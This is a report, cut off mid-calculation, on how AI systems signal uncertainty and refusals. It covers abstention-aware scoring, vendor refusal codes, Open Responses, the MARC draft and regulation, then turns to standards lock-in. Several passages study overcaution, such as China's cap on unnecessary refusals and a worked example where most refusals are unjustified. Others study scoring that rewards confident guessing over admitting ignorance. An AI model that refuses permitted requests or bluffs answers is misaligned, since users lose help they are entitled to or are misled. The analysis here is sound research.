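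Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong on average. If it abstains on them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Guessing gives higher accuracy, although a user would probably prefer that the model abstain.

Penalties for wrong answers change this. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering pays only above a confidence of *L*/(1 + *L*), by the same calculation as for OpenAI's ranking of responses. To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence *t*, the test should therefore set

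*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75, and 9 points when it is 0.9. With a 3-point penalty, the guesser in the example scores 68 − 96 = −28, and the model that abstains still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating *t* and the penalty in each question's instructions. Otherwise it is unclear whether a model should be cautious or give its best guess, and developers are unlikely to agree on a hidden threshold. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing false statements.

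In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 4,326 short factual questions and a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a vendor judged on accuracy would have rejected it. Under scoring that deducted one point for each error, every model scored higher with the safeguard. GPT-5's average score per question, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

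The same experiment tested whether a stated threshold means the same thing in every model. Kalai and colleagues stated scoring rules equivalent to a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, under which a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero, meaning that fewer than three quarters of the answers each gave were right. They also scored below zero at the 90% threshold. The models responded to the instruction by abstaining more as the threshold rose, but their answers were still less accurate than it required.

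At least one widely published test, AA-Omniscience, now deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Artificial Analysis includes it in *All evaluations* and scores it from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, which implies a one-point penalty and a 50% confidence threshold for answering. In recent standings from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall index with 54 points to Fable 5.1's 46. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%. A 50% threshold is far too low for questions about medicines, so even this test doesn't show whether a model is cautious enough for the daughter with the crushed tablets.

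Training can also discourage hedging directly, because the reward models that score replies during training may mark down expressions of doubt even when the answer is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how five reward models scored wrong answers with and without an expression of uncertainty. On a set of mathematics questions, four of the five scored the uncertain version higher in less than 6% of cases. After a correction designed to cancel this bias, all five scored it higher in 46% to 66% of cases. *Relying on the Unreliable*, an earlier paper, found the same tendency in a reward model and in human raters. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0 and hedged ones −1.9. A standard for labels would therefore conflict with part of training unless vendors changed how they score replies.

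### What a portable label would need

For a label to mean the same thing in every model, a standard would have to fix the accuracy the label stands for and let the cut-off vary. "High" might mean that at least 90% of the answers with that label are right. Model C might reach this with a cut-off at a raw score of 80%, while model D might need 97% or never reach it. The standard would also have to prevent vendors from meeting the target by labelling almost nothing "high" or by calling every answer "medium". Publishing the share of answers that receive each label, and how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones, would expose both tactics.

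Every vendor would need to test its labels on the same questions, or at least on questions of the same kind and difficulty. If one vendor uses school science and another uses graduate science, "90% right" describes different abilities. The questions should also resemble real use. Most of the evidence here comes from multiple-choice tests and short factual questions, while users ask long, vague questions that leave out details, as in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. And the test questions would have to stay out of the training data, or a model could pass by memorising the answers.

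The standard should require results for each subject, because an average can hide a weak subject. Tao and colleagues found that discrimination was about 10% better in subjects they classed as reasoning, such as mathematics and physics, than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. A vendor could use a stricter cut-off for law or withhold the "high" label in that subject. Broad categories may not be enough, because Liu and colleagues found that a hedge's past accuracy predicted its accuracy on new questions from the same set to within 6 points for medical exam questions, but only to within 16 points for MMLU, a test that mixes many subjects.

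Testing by subject takes many questions. If a share *p* of *n* labelled answers is right, the margin of error is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 answers, 90% of them right, the margin is about 4 percentage points. If a model labels only 5% of its answers "low", collecting 200 of them takes about 4,000 questions, and ten subjects would take 40,000. Software can ask them quickly, but someone has to write them and be sure of the answers.

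Vendors would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model. They would also have to test the product with the same standing instructions and settings that users get. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning mode improved calibration and that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run usually made its confidence scores slightly worse. A label tested on the full model may therefore be wrong for the compressed one. Because developers can update some models without notice, an outside tester can't always be sure that the model it certified is the one people are using. A label could carry the version and date of its last test, and expire if the vendor changed the model without repeating the test.

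Finally, the standard would have to define whether the label covers each statement or the whole answer. If a long answer contains ten independent statements, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A "high confidence" label could then be accurate for each statement but not for the whole answer. For the daughter, the label would have to apply to the statement about crushing the tablets, not to the whole answer, which also correctly explains what the medicine is for.

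## Which shared conventions already exist in software and in law?

Software developers have a common format that can carry a refusal, but it has no agreed list of reasons for refusing and no field for how likely an answer is to be right. Laws in China, the United States and the European Union cover how often a system may refuse, when it should express doubt and what its vendor must disclose, but they mostly leave the wording to vendors.

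### What vendors tell software

When Anthropic's safety filters stop a request, the program that sent it receives the stop reason "refusal". The response still has the status code 200, which means success in HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, so developers who monitor only error rates will miss these refusals. Refused requests sent in a batch are also counted as successes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop reasons, including ones for a finished answer, a tool call and an answer cut off at a length limit. A refusal also comes with the policy category behind it. In an example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the category is "cyber" and a sentence explains that the request could enable cyber harm.

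The "refusal" code covers only what the filters stop. If Claude itself writes "I can't help with that", the program receives ordinary text, presumably with the same stop reason as a finished answer. Requests that fail Anthropic's input or copyright checks return a 400 error. An app that passes on the daughter's question about crushed tablets could therefore receive a refusal in any of three forms, and a refusal in ordinary text is the hardest to detect.

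Codes can also differ between one vendor's products. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can end with the code for a normal finish, so Anthropic tells developers to check a second field.

Anthropic says developers can usually get a response to a refused request by sending it to another Claude model, and it offers to do this automatically. This is convenient if the filter blocked the request by mistake, but the refusal code helps the user only if the app shows them what happened.

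OpenAI's *Streaming events* describes a content type called "refusal" alongside the usual type for text. The type is sent before the words, so a program can display a refusal differently from the start. The refusal contains the model's own words but no category. OpenAI introduced this type in 2024 for answers that must fit a developer's template, which a written refusal would break. In free conversation, a model may still refuse in ordinary text. OpenAI uses a separate code, "content_filter", for output that a filter stopped.

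Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* has the longest list, with 17 values for why a model stopped, including "SAFETY", "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", "RECITATION" for text that may repeat a source, and "SPII" for sensitive personal information. "BLOCKLIST" means the text contained a term from a configured list, so the developer can tell a banned word from a general safety rule. A separate list, for prompts that Google blocks before the model writes anything, includes "JAILBREAK" for attempts to get round the rules. According to a reply in a Google developer forum, *FinishReason*, blocked requests also return status 200, with the reason inside the response.

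| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter stopped the output | "refusal", with a policy category | "content_filter" | One of several codes, such as "SAFETY" |
| The model wrote a refusal | Ordinary text | Refusal content or ordinary text | No separate code |
| The answer hit the length limit set by the developer | "max_tokens" | Incomplete, with a reason | "MAX_TOKENS" |
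| The model didn't know the answer | No code | No code | No code |

The vendors agree most on length limits, which are easy for software to detect. Anthropic advises developers to tell readers when an answer has been cut short. None of the three vendors has a code for abstention. A reply of "I don't know" ends normally, so only its text shows that the model abstained.

Even in a long list of codes, a single code can have more than one meaning. When Google blocks a prompt with the code "OTHER", the reason may be the prompt's language or harmful content. The user could fix a language problem by asking in English, but rewording a forbidden request is unlikely to help. An app that receives "OTHER" can't tell its user whether switching to English would work.

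Google also sends safety ratings, which give the probability and severity of harm in each category on a scale from "negligible" to "high". The ratings cover offensive or dangerous content, not accuracy, so a wrong but polite answer about tablets might rate "negligible" in every category. A developer could mistake these ratings for confidence in the answer.

The closest thing to a confidence signal is the average log probability of an answer's tokens, which is the logarithm of the length-adjusted score described earlier. Google Cloud describes a higher average as a sign of a more confident and coherent response, but the average is a raw score that needs correcting before anyone uses it as a label.

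Google once gave developers another score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly a source supported a passage in the answer. Gemini 2.5 and later models return an empty list of scores. Any product that used the score to mark weakly supported statements would have lost it when moving to a newer model. A standard could prevent such losses by requiring vendors to keep filling a field or to announce its removal.

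### What a gateway loses

Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service that translates between one application and several vendors. The gateway has to fit every vendor's codes into one list, which can be short. For example, the Python library from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, defines five reasons for finishing: "stop", "length", "tool_calls", "content_filter" and "error".

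Suppose a shop's assistant left 100 requests unfulfilled in a week. The vendor's safety rules stopped 40 of them, and the shop's own blocklist stopped 20. Another 10 answers were stopped because they repeated a source too closely, and the model answered the remaining 30 requests with a written refusal. A gateway that used only the five codes would probably report 70 as "content_filter" and 30 as "stop".

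The shop would then count 70 refusals instead of 100. It also couldn't see that a fifth of the total came from its own blocklist, which it could correct that afternoon. Customers would lose information too, because the app couldn't distinguish a question that contained a banned word from a request that broke the vendor's rules.

The gateway can avoid most of this loss by passing on the vendor's original code alongside the common one. OpenTelemetry's library allows any text as a finish reason, so developers can keep the detail. But an application that reads the original codes has to handle every vendor's list, which is the work the gateway was supposed to remove.

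Passing on the original code can't recover the 30 refusals that the model wrote as text. The gateway would need a second model to classify the replies. This can work quite well, as it did for Li and colleagues, but it adds cost and delay to every answer, and the second model has access only to the reason the first model gave.

### Open Responses

Open Responses' *Specification* defines a common format for requests and replies, based on OpenAI's interface, so that developers can write one program for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The format launched on January 15, 2026, and a further version followed on April 24 (Open Responses, *Changelog*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, expected OpenRouter, a gateway that backs the format, to bring it to almost every existing model. Other backers include Hugging Face, Ollama and Vercel, which supply widely used tools for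 running models.

Open Responses (2026), a machine-readable format definition, includes OpenAI's refusal content type, which has a field for the refusal text but none for a category. Anthropic's "cyber" category therefore has no standard place in it. The definition requires a reason when a response is incomplete but accepts any text, so one vendor could write "safety" and another "policy_block" for the same event.

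A message can contain several parts, so a vendor could send a useful general answer as text, with a separate refusal part identifying what is missing. Software could then recognise that the model had openly answered only part of the request, without interpreting the wording. But vendors don't have to use the format this way, and if a model left something out without disclosing it, the message would contain only the text part.

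The two documents also conflict over whether every message from a model contains output text. According to the specification, a program can safely assume that it does, but the machine-readable definition allows a message that contains only a refusal. A developer who relied on the specification could write an app that shows a blank screen or crashes when a model refuses. Google's compatible interface had a similar problem when it rejected OpenAI's empty refusal field.

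Open Responses has no field for confidence in an answer. The April version made it optional for vendors to include the log probabilities of individual tokens. Developers who want a confidence label have to create their own, and can use these probabilities as one input when a vendor supplies them.

It does more for limits on conversation length. A developer can set "truncation" to "auto", which lets the service drop earlier parts of a conversation that is too long for the model. Under "disabled", the service must return an error instead. An app for carers could choose "disabled" and, when it gets the error, ask the daughter to repeat the name of the medicine. With "auto", the response repeats the setting, which shows that the service was allowed to cut the conversation but not whether it did.

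Vendors can add their own fields. Open Responses warns that these fields reduce portability and advises developers not to base agreements between vendors on them. It recommends that developers instead propose common patterns to the project's steering committee, which should consider features that leading models widely adopt. A list of refusal categories could enter the format this way, but several vendors would first have to use similar categories, and Anthropic's and Google's lists currently divide refusals quite differently.

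Software can also test whether a service follows the format. Willison noted at the launch that the project had published tests for services that send responses, but none for the programs that receive them. Tests for receiving programs would matter for refusals, because an app can fail to show a refusal that the service reported correctly.

### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines standard names for what a company records about its AI systems, such as the model that wrote the response, the number of tokens and the finish reasons. It has no separate item for a refusal or for the model's confidence, and it doesn't affect what users see.

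OpenTelemetry's conventions have a place for scores that an evaluator gives a response afterwards, with a label such as "correct" or "pass". A company could check a sample of answers, record which were right and compare the results between models. But the conventions don't define what a score means. According to OpenTelemetry's notes, a 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another, so two companies that follow the conventions exactly may still be unable to compare their results.

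The conventions are also unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could develop independently. As of August 21, they were still marked "Development" there and had no official release. That leaves time to add a common code for refusals before companies build much around the current list.

### A proposal for signalling uncertainty

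c4tz (2026), in *MARC*, proposes a much fuller set of signals. MARC would have a system record why it is uncertain, what it decided to do about it, and how confident it is. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one. This draft comes from a single author under a pseudonym, as an independent submission, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

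The system must name one main source of uncertainty from a list of five. Each source points towards certain actions:

| Source | Meaning | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The request is unclear or leaves something out | Ask the user |
| Missing evidence | The system lacks information, or has only old information | Look it up |
| Capability limit | The system can't do the task reliably | Use a tool if one would help, otherwise decline or pass the case on |
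| Conflicting evidence | The available information disagrees | Look further, use a tool or pass the case on |
| Safety | A policy, law or safety rule restricts the response | Follow the rule |

At each step, the system chooses exactly one of seven actions: answer, ask for clarification, retrieve information, use a tool, deliberate for longer, abstain, or escalate to a person or a higher authority. After it retrieves information, uses a tool or deliberates, it assesses the request again. The first version of the draft, which c4tz published in April 2026, listed six actions in its summary and omitted deliberation.

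Suppose the daughter asks about her father's tablets without saying whether they are the slow-release kind. The system records ambiguity as the main source of uncertainty and asks her which kind they are. Once she replies, the main source is missing evidence, so the system looks for the official leaflet. If it finds the leaflet, it can answer from it. Otherwise, it abstains or sends her to a pharmacist. Under MARC, a system should answer directly only when no other action would improve reliability enough to be worthwhile. This resembles the earlier rule for when a user should check an answer, but here the system does the checking.

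MARC separates two easily confused estimates. Before answering, the system estimates from 0 to 1 how reliably it can handle the request with what it has. After writing an answer, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. c4tz keeps the two apart partly because of evidence that models become biased in favour of an answer once they have committed to it.

The system also scores each of the five sources of uncertainty from 0 to 1. In one example from the draft, ambiguity scores 0.78, missing evidence 0.22, capability limit 0.18, conflicting evidence 0.05 and safety 0. These add up to 1.23, which the draft allows because each score measures how much that problem matters, not its share of a total. The full record is for logs and other software. Users would normally see only the response, a confidence band, what the confidence refers to, the source of uncertainty and a suggested next step.

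MARC requires each record to state whether the band applies to an answer, to the suitability of answering directly, or to the chosen action. Otherwise, if the assistant asks the daughter which tablets she has and displays "low confidence", she might think the label applies to the question, when it means that a direct answer would be unreliable at this point.

MARC standardises three confidence bands, "low", "medium" and "high", but not how accurate they are. Each vendor sets its own thresholds and must publish them if it claims to follow MARC. c4tz concedes that the labels are not fully portable without this documentation, and that a system shouldn't assume another system's "high" means the same as its own. Software could read the published thresholds and adjust, but the daughter would see the same word from vendors with quite different thresholds.

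MARC does better on the reasons for declining. It distinguishes an unclear request, missing information and a lack of ability, so users can get different next steps, which a plain "I can't help" doesn't offer. But its "safety" category combines the vendor's policies, the law and other restrictions, so a misread question and a ban on all medical questions would get the same code. The daughter could learn whether to explain herself or go elsewhere only from the free-text suggestion for a next step.

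A MARC record must also name a source of uncertainty even when almost no uncertainty remains. "None" isn't an allowed value, though a vendor may add a private value. A system that displayed these records literally would show a source of uncertainty even when it named the capital of France. People would soon learn to ignore these notices, as they do other warnings that appear on everything.

c4tz also gives advice on wording. Notices should be short, partly because of what Steyvers and colleagues found about long explanations. Vendors should avoid percentages unless they have calibrated them and tested how people use them. The draft recommends "the request is ambiguous" over "I feel unsure", to avoid suggesting that the system has feelings. This may have a cost, because a vendor that followed the advice strictly would probably also drop "I'm not sure, but", the kind of first-person hedge that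 worked best in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

A MARC record is only as reliable as the system that produces it. c4tz describes a record as an assertion, not proof, and warns that someone could forge one or write a prompt that manipulates its fields. A model can also follow the format without being accurate or well calibrated. An outside tester could use the records to check this, but the draft doesn't require it.

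Internet-Drafts expire within six months unless the author posts a new version. Version 02 of c4tz's MARC draft is dated May 3, 2026, and was due to expire on November 4. Vendors can borrow ideas from an expired draft, but the IETF advises against citing any draft as more than work in progress. For now, MARC is better treated as a list of design questions than as a convention for vendors to follow.

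### A web code for legal blocks

The web already has a standard signal for one kind of refusal. A server can return status 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", when a legal demand prevents it from providing a page. The IETF published the standard, Tim Bray's *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles*, as RFC 7725 in 2016.

Before the 451 status code, a server that blocked a page for legal reasons would often return 403, "Forbidden", which could also mean that the visitor lacked a password. With 451, the server should explain who made the demand, which law it relies on, and which people and pages it covers. The server can use a separate field to name the organisation carrying out the block, since an internet provider may be enforcing a court's demand.

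Mark Nottingham, who chaired the IETF's working group on HTTP, at first resisted adding status code 451 ("Unavailable For Legal Reasons") because status numbers are scarce and he saw no obvious way for a program to act on this one. He changed his mind after websites began to experiment with it and groups that track censorship said they wanted to search the web for it. A code can therefore be useful even if it doesn't change what the user does next, because it lets outsiders count refusals of a particular kind.

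Status 451 has an advantage over any code for uncertainty, because a server's operator normally knows whether it has received a legal demand. AI vendors can similarly know when their own rules and filters apply. A similar AI code could record whether a restriction came from a law, the vendor or the developer, and researchers could then measure how often each one blocks an answer. The daughter would also learn whether a different assistant might help, since a vendor's rule applies only to its own models, while a law may apply to every vendor's models.

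The standard code alone can't stop a server from hiding a block by returning "not found" instead, and Bray acknowledges that some authorities may forbid the server to reveal that they demanded a block. AI vendors would have similar reasons to choose a vague code, particularly if a precise one helped people get round a filter.

### China's refusal rates

China has gone furthest in regulating how often AI systems refuse. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the country's national cybersecurity standards committee, requires providers to keep one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. In a test with at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025,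 took effect on November 1, 2025. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, but providers have a practical reason to follow it because they must pass a security assessment before they offer many public services.

These rules set measurable targets for behaviour and leave the wording of a refusal to the provider, so a model could pass with a bare "let's talk about something else". The refusal targets cover refusals based on rules, not abstentions. A model that invents an answer to an ordinary factual question doesn't breach them, although other parts of the requirements cover the accuracy of content.

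Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, a model could meet the target for necessary ones by refusing almost everything. The questions it should answer include some on sensitive subjects such as China's history, political system and ethnic groups, where an overcautious model would be most likely to refuse.

Even a 5% rate can produce many unnecessary refusals. Suppose 1 in 100 real requests deserves a refusal, and a model exactly meets the two limits. Out of 10,000 requests, it would refuse 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so only 16% of its refusals would be justified. The true share is probably higher, because most everyday questions are less sensitive than those in the test. Even so, a buyer would want to know the refusal rate on ordinary requests as well as on test questions.

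Under the 2024 requirements, a provider with a chat interface must also publish the service's limitations somewhere easy to find, such as its home page or user agreement. However, a user reading an answer about tablets is unlikely to open the agreement.

### American rules on doubt and disclaimers

In the United States, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Under the second, models must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

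This rule applies only loosely at the layer of wording. It specifies when a model should express doubt but gives no phrases, probability thresholds or acceptable error rates. A model that began every answer with "I may be wrong" would arguably satisfy the sentence about uncertainty while telling users nothing. The guidance calls for vendor documents such as a model summary and user instructions, which could describe how the model signals doubt. They wouldn't show whether those signals match the model's accuracy unless an agency also requested test results.

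The order gives agencies some leverage because contracts must require vendors to comply with the principles, and a vendor that loses a contract for noncompliance may have to pay to remove its system. Companies often sell similar models to the government and the public, so a clear federal definition of acceptable uncertainty could spread to other products, but the current text is too general to have that effect.

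Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has required health facilities and medical practices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a human. A letter or email must carry the notice prominently at the start, while an online chat must show it throughout. The law doesn't apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.

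If the daughter used a clinic's chatbot, she would therefore have a way to reach a person, which the small print in a general assistant doesn't give her. But the same notice would appear next to both right and dangerous answers, and patients would probably get used to it. The law also covers only health providers, so it wouldn't apply if she asked ChatGPT or Claude the same question at home.

### The EU's duty to state accuracy

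The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to requiring vendors to report how often their systems are right. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which accuracy metrics they used. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the system's limits, including foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy, and to help the user interpret its output. "High-risk" covers uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices.

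These duties belong to the measurement and reporting layer. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital, not to the person reading an individual answer. A hospital could use them to decide which questions its staff may put to the system, but they wouldn't mark the particular answer that is likely to be wrong. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing such a system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but it prescribes no signal for this.

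Providers of general-purpose assistants have lighter duties. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the makers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Neither article requires the assistant to tell the daughter how reliable its answers about medicines are.

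Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them because the supporting standards were not ready. Under its proposal, the rules would start no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The standards matter because the Act doesn't say how to measure accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting methods for the Commission, including some for accuracy and robustness. A provider that follows a standard the EU has officially listed is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act, so most providers would have a strong reason to use the same method.

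## How can a standard avoid fixing a poor convention too early?

A standard is less likely to lock in a poor convention if its makers test the convention on users before adopting it and can easily replace it later. Hospital alarms, for example, were standardized without enough testing. Testing once at the start isn't enough, though, because a convention can become misleading after years of use, as the browser padlock did.

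### Hospital alarms that were hard to learn

In 2006, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an edition of IEC 60601-1-8, its standard for medical device alarms, that included short melodies for eight kinds of problem. Each urgent alarm had five notes in the same rhythm, three and then two, so people had to tell the alarms apart by pitch. For example, the oxygen alarm was C, B, A, G, F, and the ventilation alarm was C, A, F, A, F.

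Experiments published between 2006 and 2008 found these melodies hard to learn and easy to confuse, and the melodies' designer published an apology for them in 2008. In a later experiment, people found a random set of sounds unrelated to the eight problems easier to learn than the melodies. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* attributes the melodies' flaws partly to the technology of the time, but describes them as more alike than that technology required.

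Researchers had already designed a better set in 1986 for an earlier version of the standard, but it was not adopted after interested parties listened to the sounds over a telephone line and gave their opinions. When researchers tested that set on nurses almost 30 years later, it outperformed the official melodies. Asking people's opinion of a signal is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can use it.

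The revision relied on experiments. Medical Xpress (2017) describes two studies by the psychologist Judy Edworthy and her colleagues, in which more than 300 people tried to recognise, remember and locate the official melodic alarms and four sets of prototypes. Two sets used auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem. Participants identified nearly all the icons correctly from the start, but still struggled with the melodies after ten rounds.

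The committee in charge of the standard then asked for tests in more realistic conditions. Anaesthetists monitoring two simulated patients identified the icons faster and more accurately than the melodies. The researchers also tried three versions of each icon, and some worked clearly better than others, so choosing the right kind of sound was not enough. AAMI, the American association that funded much of this work, released the draft sounds in its *Alarm Sounds Review* (2018) and invited other institutions to test them before the standard changed.

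The amendment came out on July 23, 2020 (IEC, 2020), 14 years after the 2006 edition. There is strong evidence that people can recognize the new sounds, but most of it comes from laboratories and simulations, which can't show how many patients the change will help. Hospitals also keep equipment for years, so staff will probably hear both the old and new sounds for some time.

### The browser padlock

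The padlock in a browser's address bar meant that the connection was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't read or alter what passed between the user and the site. It didn't show whether the site's owner was honest. SlashGear's *Why Google Chrome Is Replacing Its Unnecessary Lock Icon* traces the icon to around February 1995, when Netscape introduced an early form of web encryption. Few sites used encryption then. Google's developers, quoted by Chrome Unboxed, recall that Internet Explorer once interrupted users with an alert to say that a connection was secure.

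Google redesigned the padlock icon in 2016 because its research found that many users misunderstood it. The redesign didn't solve the problem. In further research in 2021, only 11% of participants correctly understood the padlock's precise meaning, according to a company statement quoted by 9to5Google. Knowing the precise meaning is a demanding test, so the other 89% didn't necessarily trust every site with a padlock. But the misreading was common enough for the FBI to warn the public that a padlock doesn't show a site is safe. Nearly all phishing sites had one.

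The padlock also became less informative as encryption spread. Suppose that at first 40% of honest sites and 5% of phishing sites use encryption. A padlock is then eight times as common on honest sites as on phishing sites, so even a user who misunderstands it gets some protection. If the figures rise to 97% and 95%, the padlock is almost equally common on both and no longer helps the user tell them apart. Google reported in May 2023 that 97% of actual traffic was encrypted.

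Google announced the padlock's replacement on May 2, 2023, in the Chromium Blog post *An Update on the Lock Icon*. From September, Chrome showed a "tune" icon that opens the site's settings. Google chose this icon partly because it does not imply "trustworthy", according to security researcher Scott Helme in *It's been a really long time coming*. On iPhones, Google removed the padlock without replacing it.

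Testing before 2006 would probably have exposed the problem with the alarms, because the melodies were hard to learn from the start. An early test of the padlock might have shown that people misread it, but not that nearly every phishing site would one day display it. AI signals could also become less informative as their use spreads. A mark for "checked against a source" would be useful while only careful systems earned it, but less so once every assistant attached some source to every answer. A standard therefore needs regular retesting, even if its first test goes well.

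### Why poor conventions persist

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Some small event, such as a dog running into the road, may give one side a lead, and eventually everyone drives on that side. The winning side may not be the better one, and no driver can gain by switching alone.

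Arthur's model makes this precise. Suppose developers choose one after another, in random order, between two lists of refusal codes, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. For a developer who prefers A, the payoffs are

A: *a* + *r* × (number who have already chosen A)

B: *b* + *r* × (number who have already chosen B),

where *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is the benefit from each earlier adopter. She will choose B anyway if its lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If *a* is 10, *b* is 8 and *r* is 0.1, that happens once B is more than 20 adopters ahead. Developers who prefer B were going to choose it in any case, so from then on everyone chooses B and its lead can only grow. When the lead reaches 100, someone would have to pay this developer more than 8 units to choose A, four times the amount by which she originally preferred it.

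All the developers in this example are well informed and choose sensibly, so better information alone wouldn't prevent lock-in. Arthur adds in a later paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that expectations can make lock-in worse. If developers believe list B will win, perhaps because a large vendor has announced support for it, they have reason to choose it before it is ahead.

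*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) identifies three causes of lock-in in the history of the standard keyboard. Typists' skills had to match their machines, a layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it, and typists rarely switched because retraining was costly. Only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s, but touch typing arrived late in that decade and its first users learned it on QWERTY. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY too, because changing a keyboard was cheaper than retraining typists.

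AI vendors are in a similar position. A vendor can change a phrase for all its users in one update, but users then have to unlearn the old one, and developers may have to rewrite software that depended on it. Vendors are therefore under pressure to keep the phrases people already know.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, explain why people may hesitate to leave a poor standard even if they would all benefit from a better one. When the change is gradual, the first to switch bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility, so each may wait for the others, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Conversely, newcomers may rush to a new standard without considering the people left on the old one, which produces "excess momentum". A clinic whose software recognises only the old refusal codes would be stranded in this way if vendors stopped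 sending them.

### Is QWERTY a good example?

David argues that the typewriter industry settled "prematurely" on "the wrong system", QWERTY. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which seemed to show that faster typing on August Dvorak's rival layout would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. But in *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout.

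*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the flaws in the Navy study. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. This counted the QWERTY group's early progress as part of its starting speed, which cut its measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

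Three studies by ergonomists put the Dvorak layout's advantage at 2% to 6%. If that is right, many typists would gain too little to justify retraining, and keeping QWERTY would be reasonable.

QWERTY may also have been a good design for its time. Early typewriters could jam when someone typed two letters on neighbouring typebars, the metal arms that print the letters, in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Neil Kay counted how often such pairs appear in *A Tale of Two Cities*. On a typewriter from 1896, there would be 158 with QWERTY, 5,099 with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 with an alphabetical one. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, conclude that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for the machine and not an accident of history.

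This undermines the claim that chance selected an inferior keyboard, but not the idea that a convention can outlast the problem it solved, since modern keyboards have no typebars to jam. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, who found no cases of people staying with a worse product in their laboratory markets. The hospital alarms are better evidence that a poor standard can persist, because experiments compared the old sounds directly with better ones. The old sounds persisted under a formal standard rather than through market competition alone, and vendors considering an AI standard face a similar risk.

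### Adopt now or test first?

Suppose vendors are considering a shared convention and expect to need one for ten years. Compared with having none, a good convention yields 3 units of benefit a year and a poor one yields −1. If they adopt the current proposal at once, it has a 50% chance of being good. If they spend a year testing and improving it, they gain nothing in that year, but the chance rises to 80%. If the choice is permanent, the expected totals are

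adopt now: 10 × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1) = 10

test first: 9 × (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1) = 19.8.

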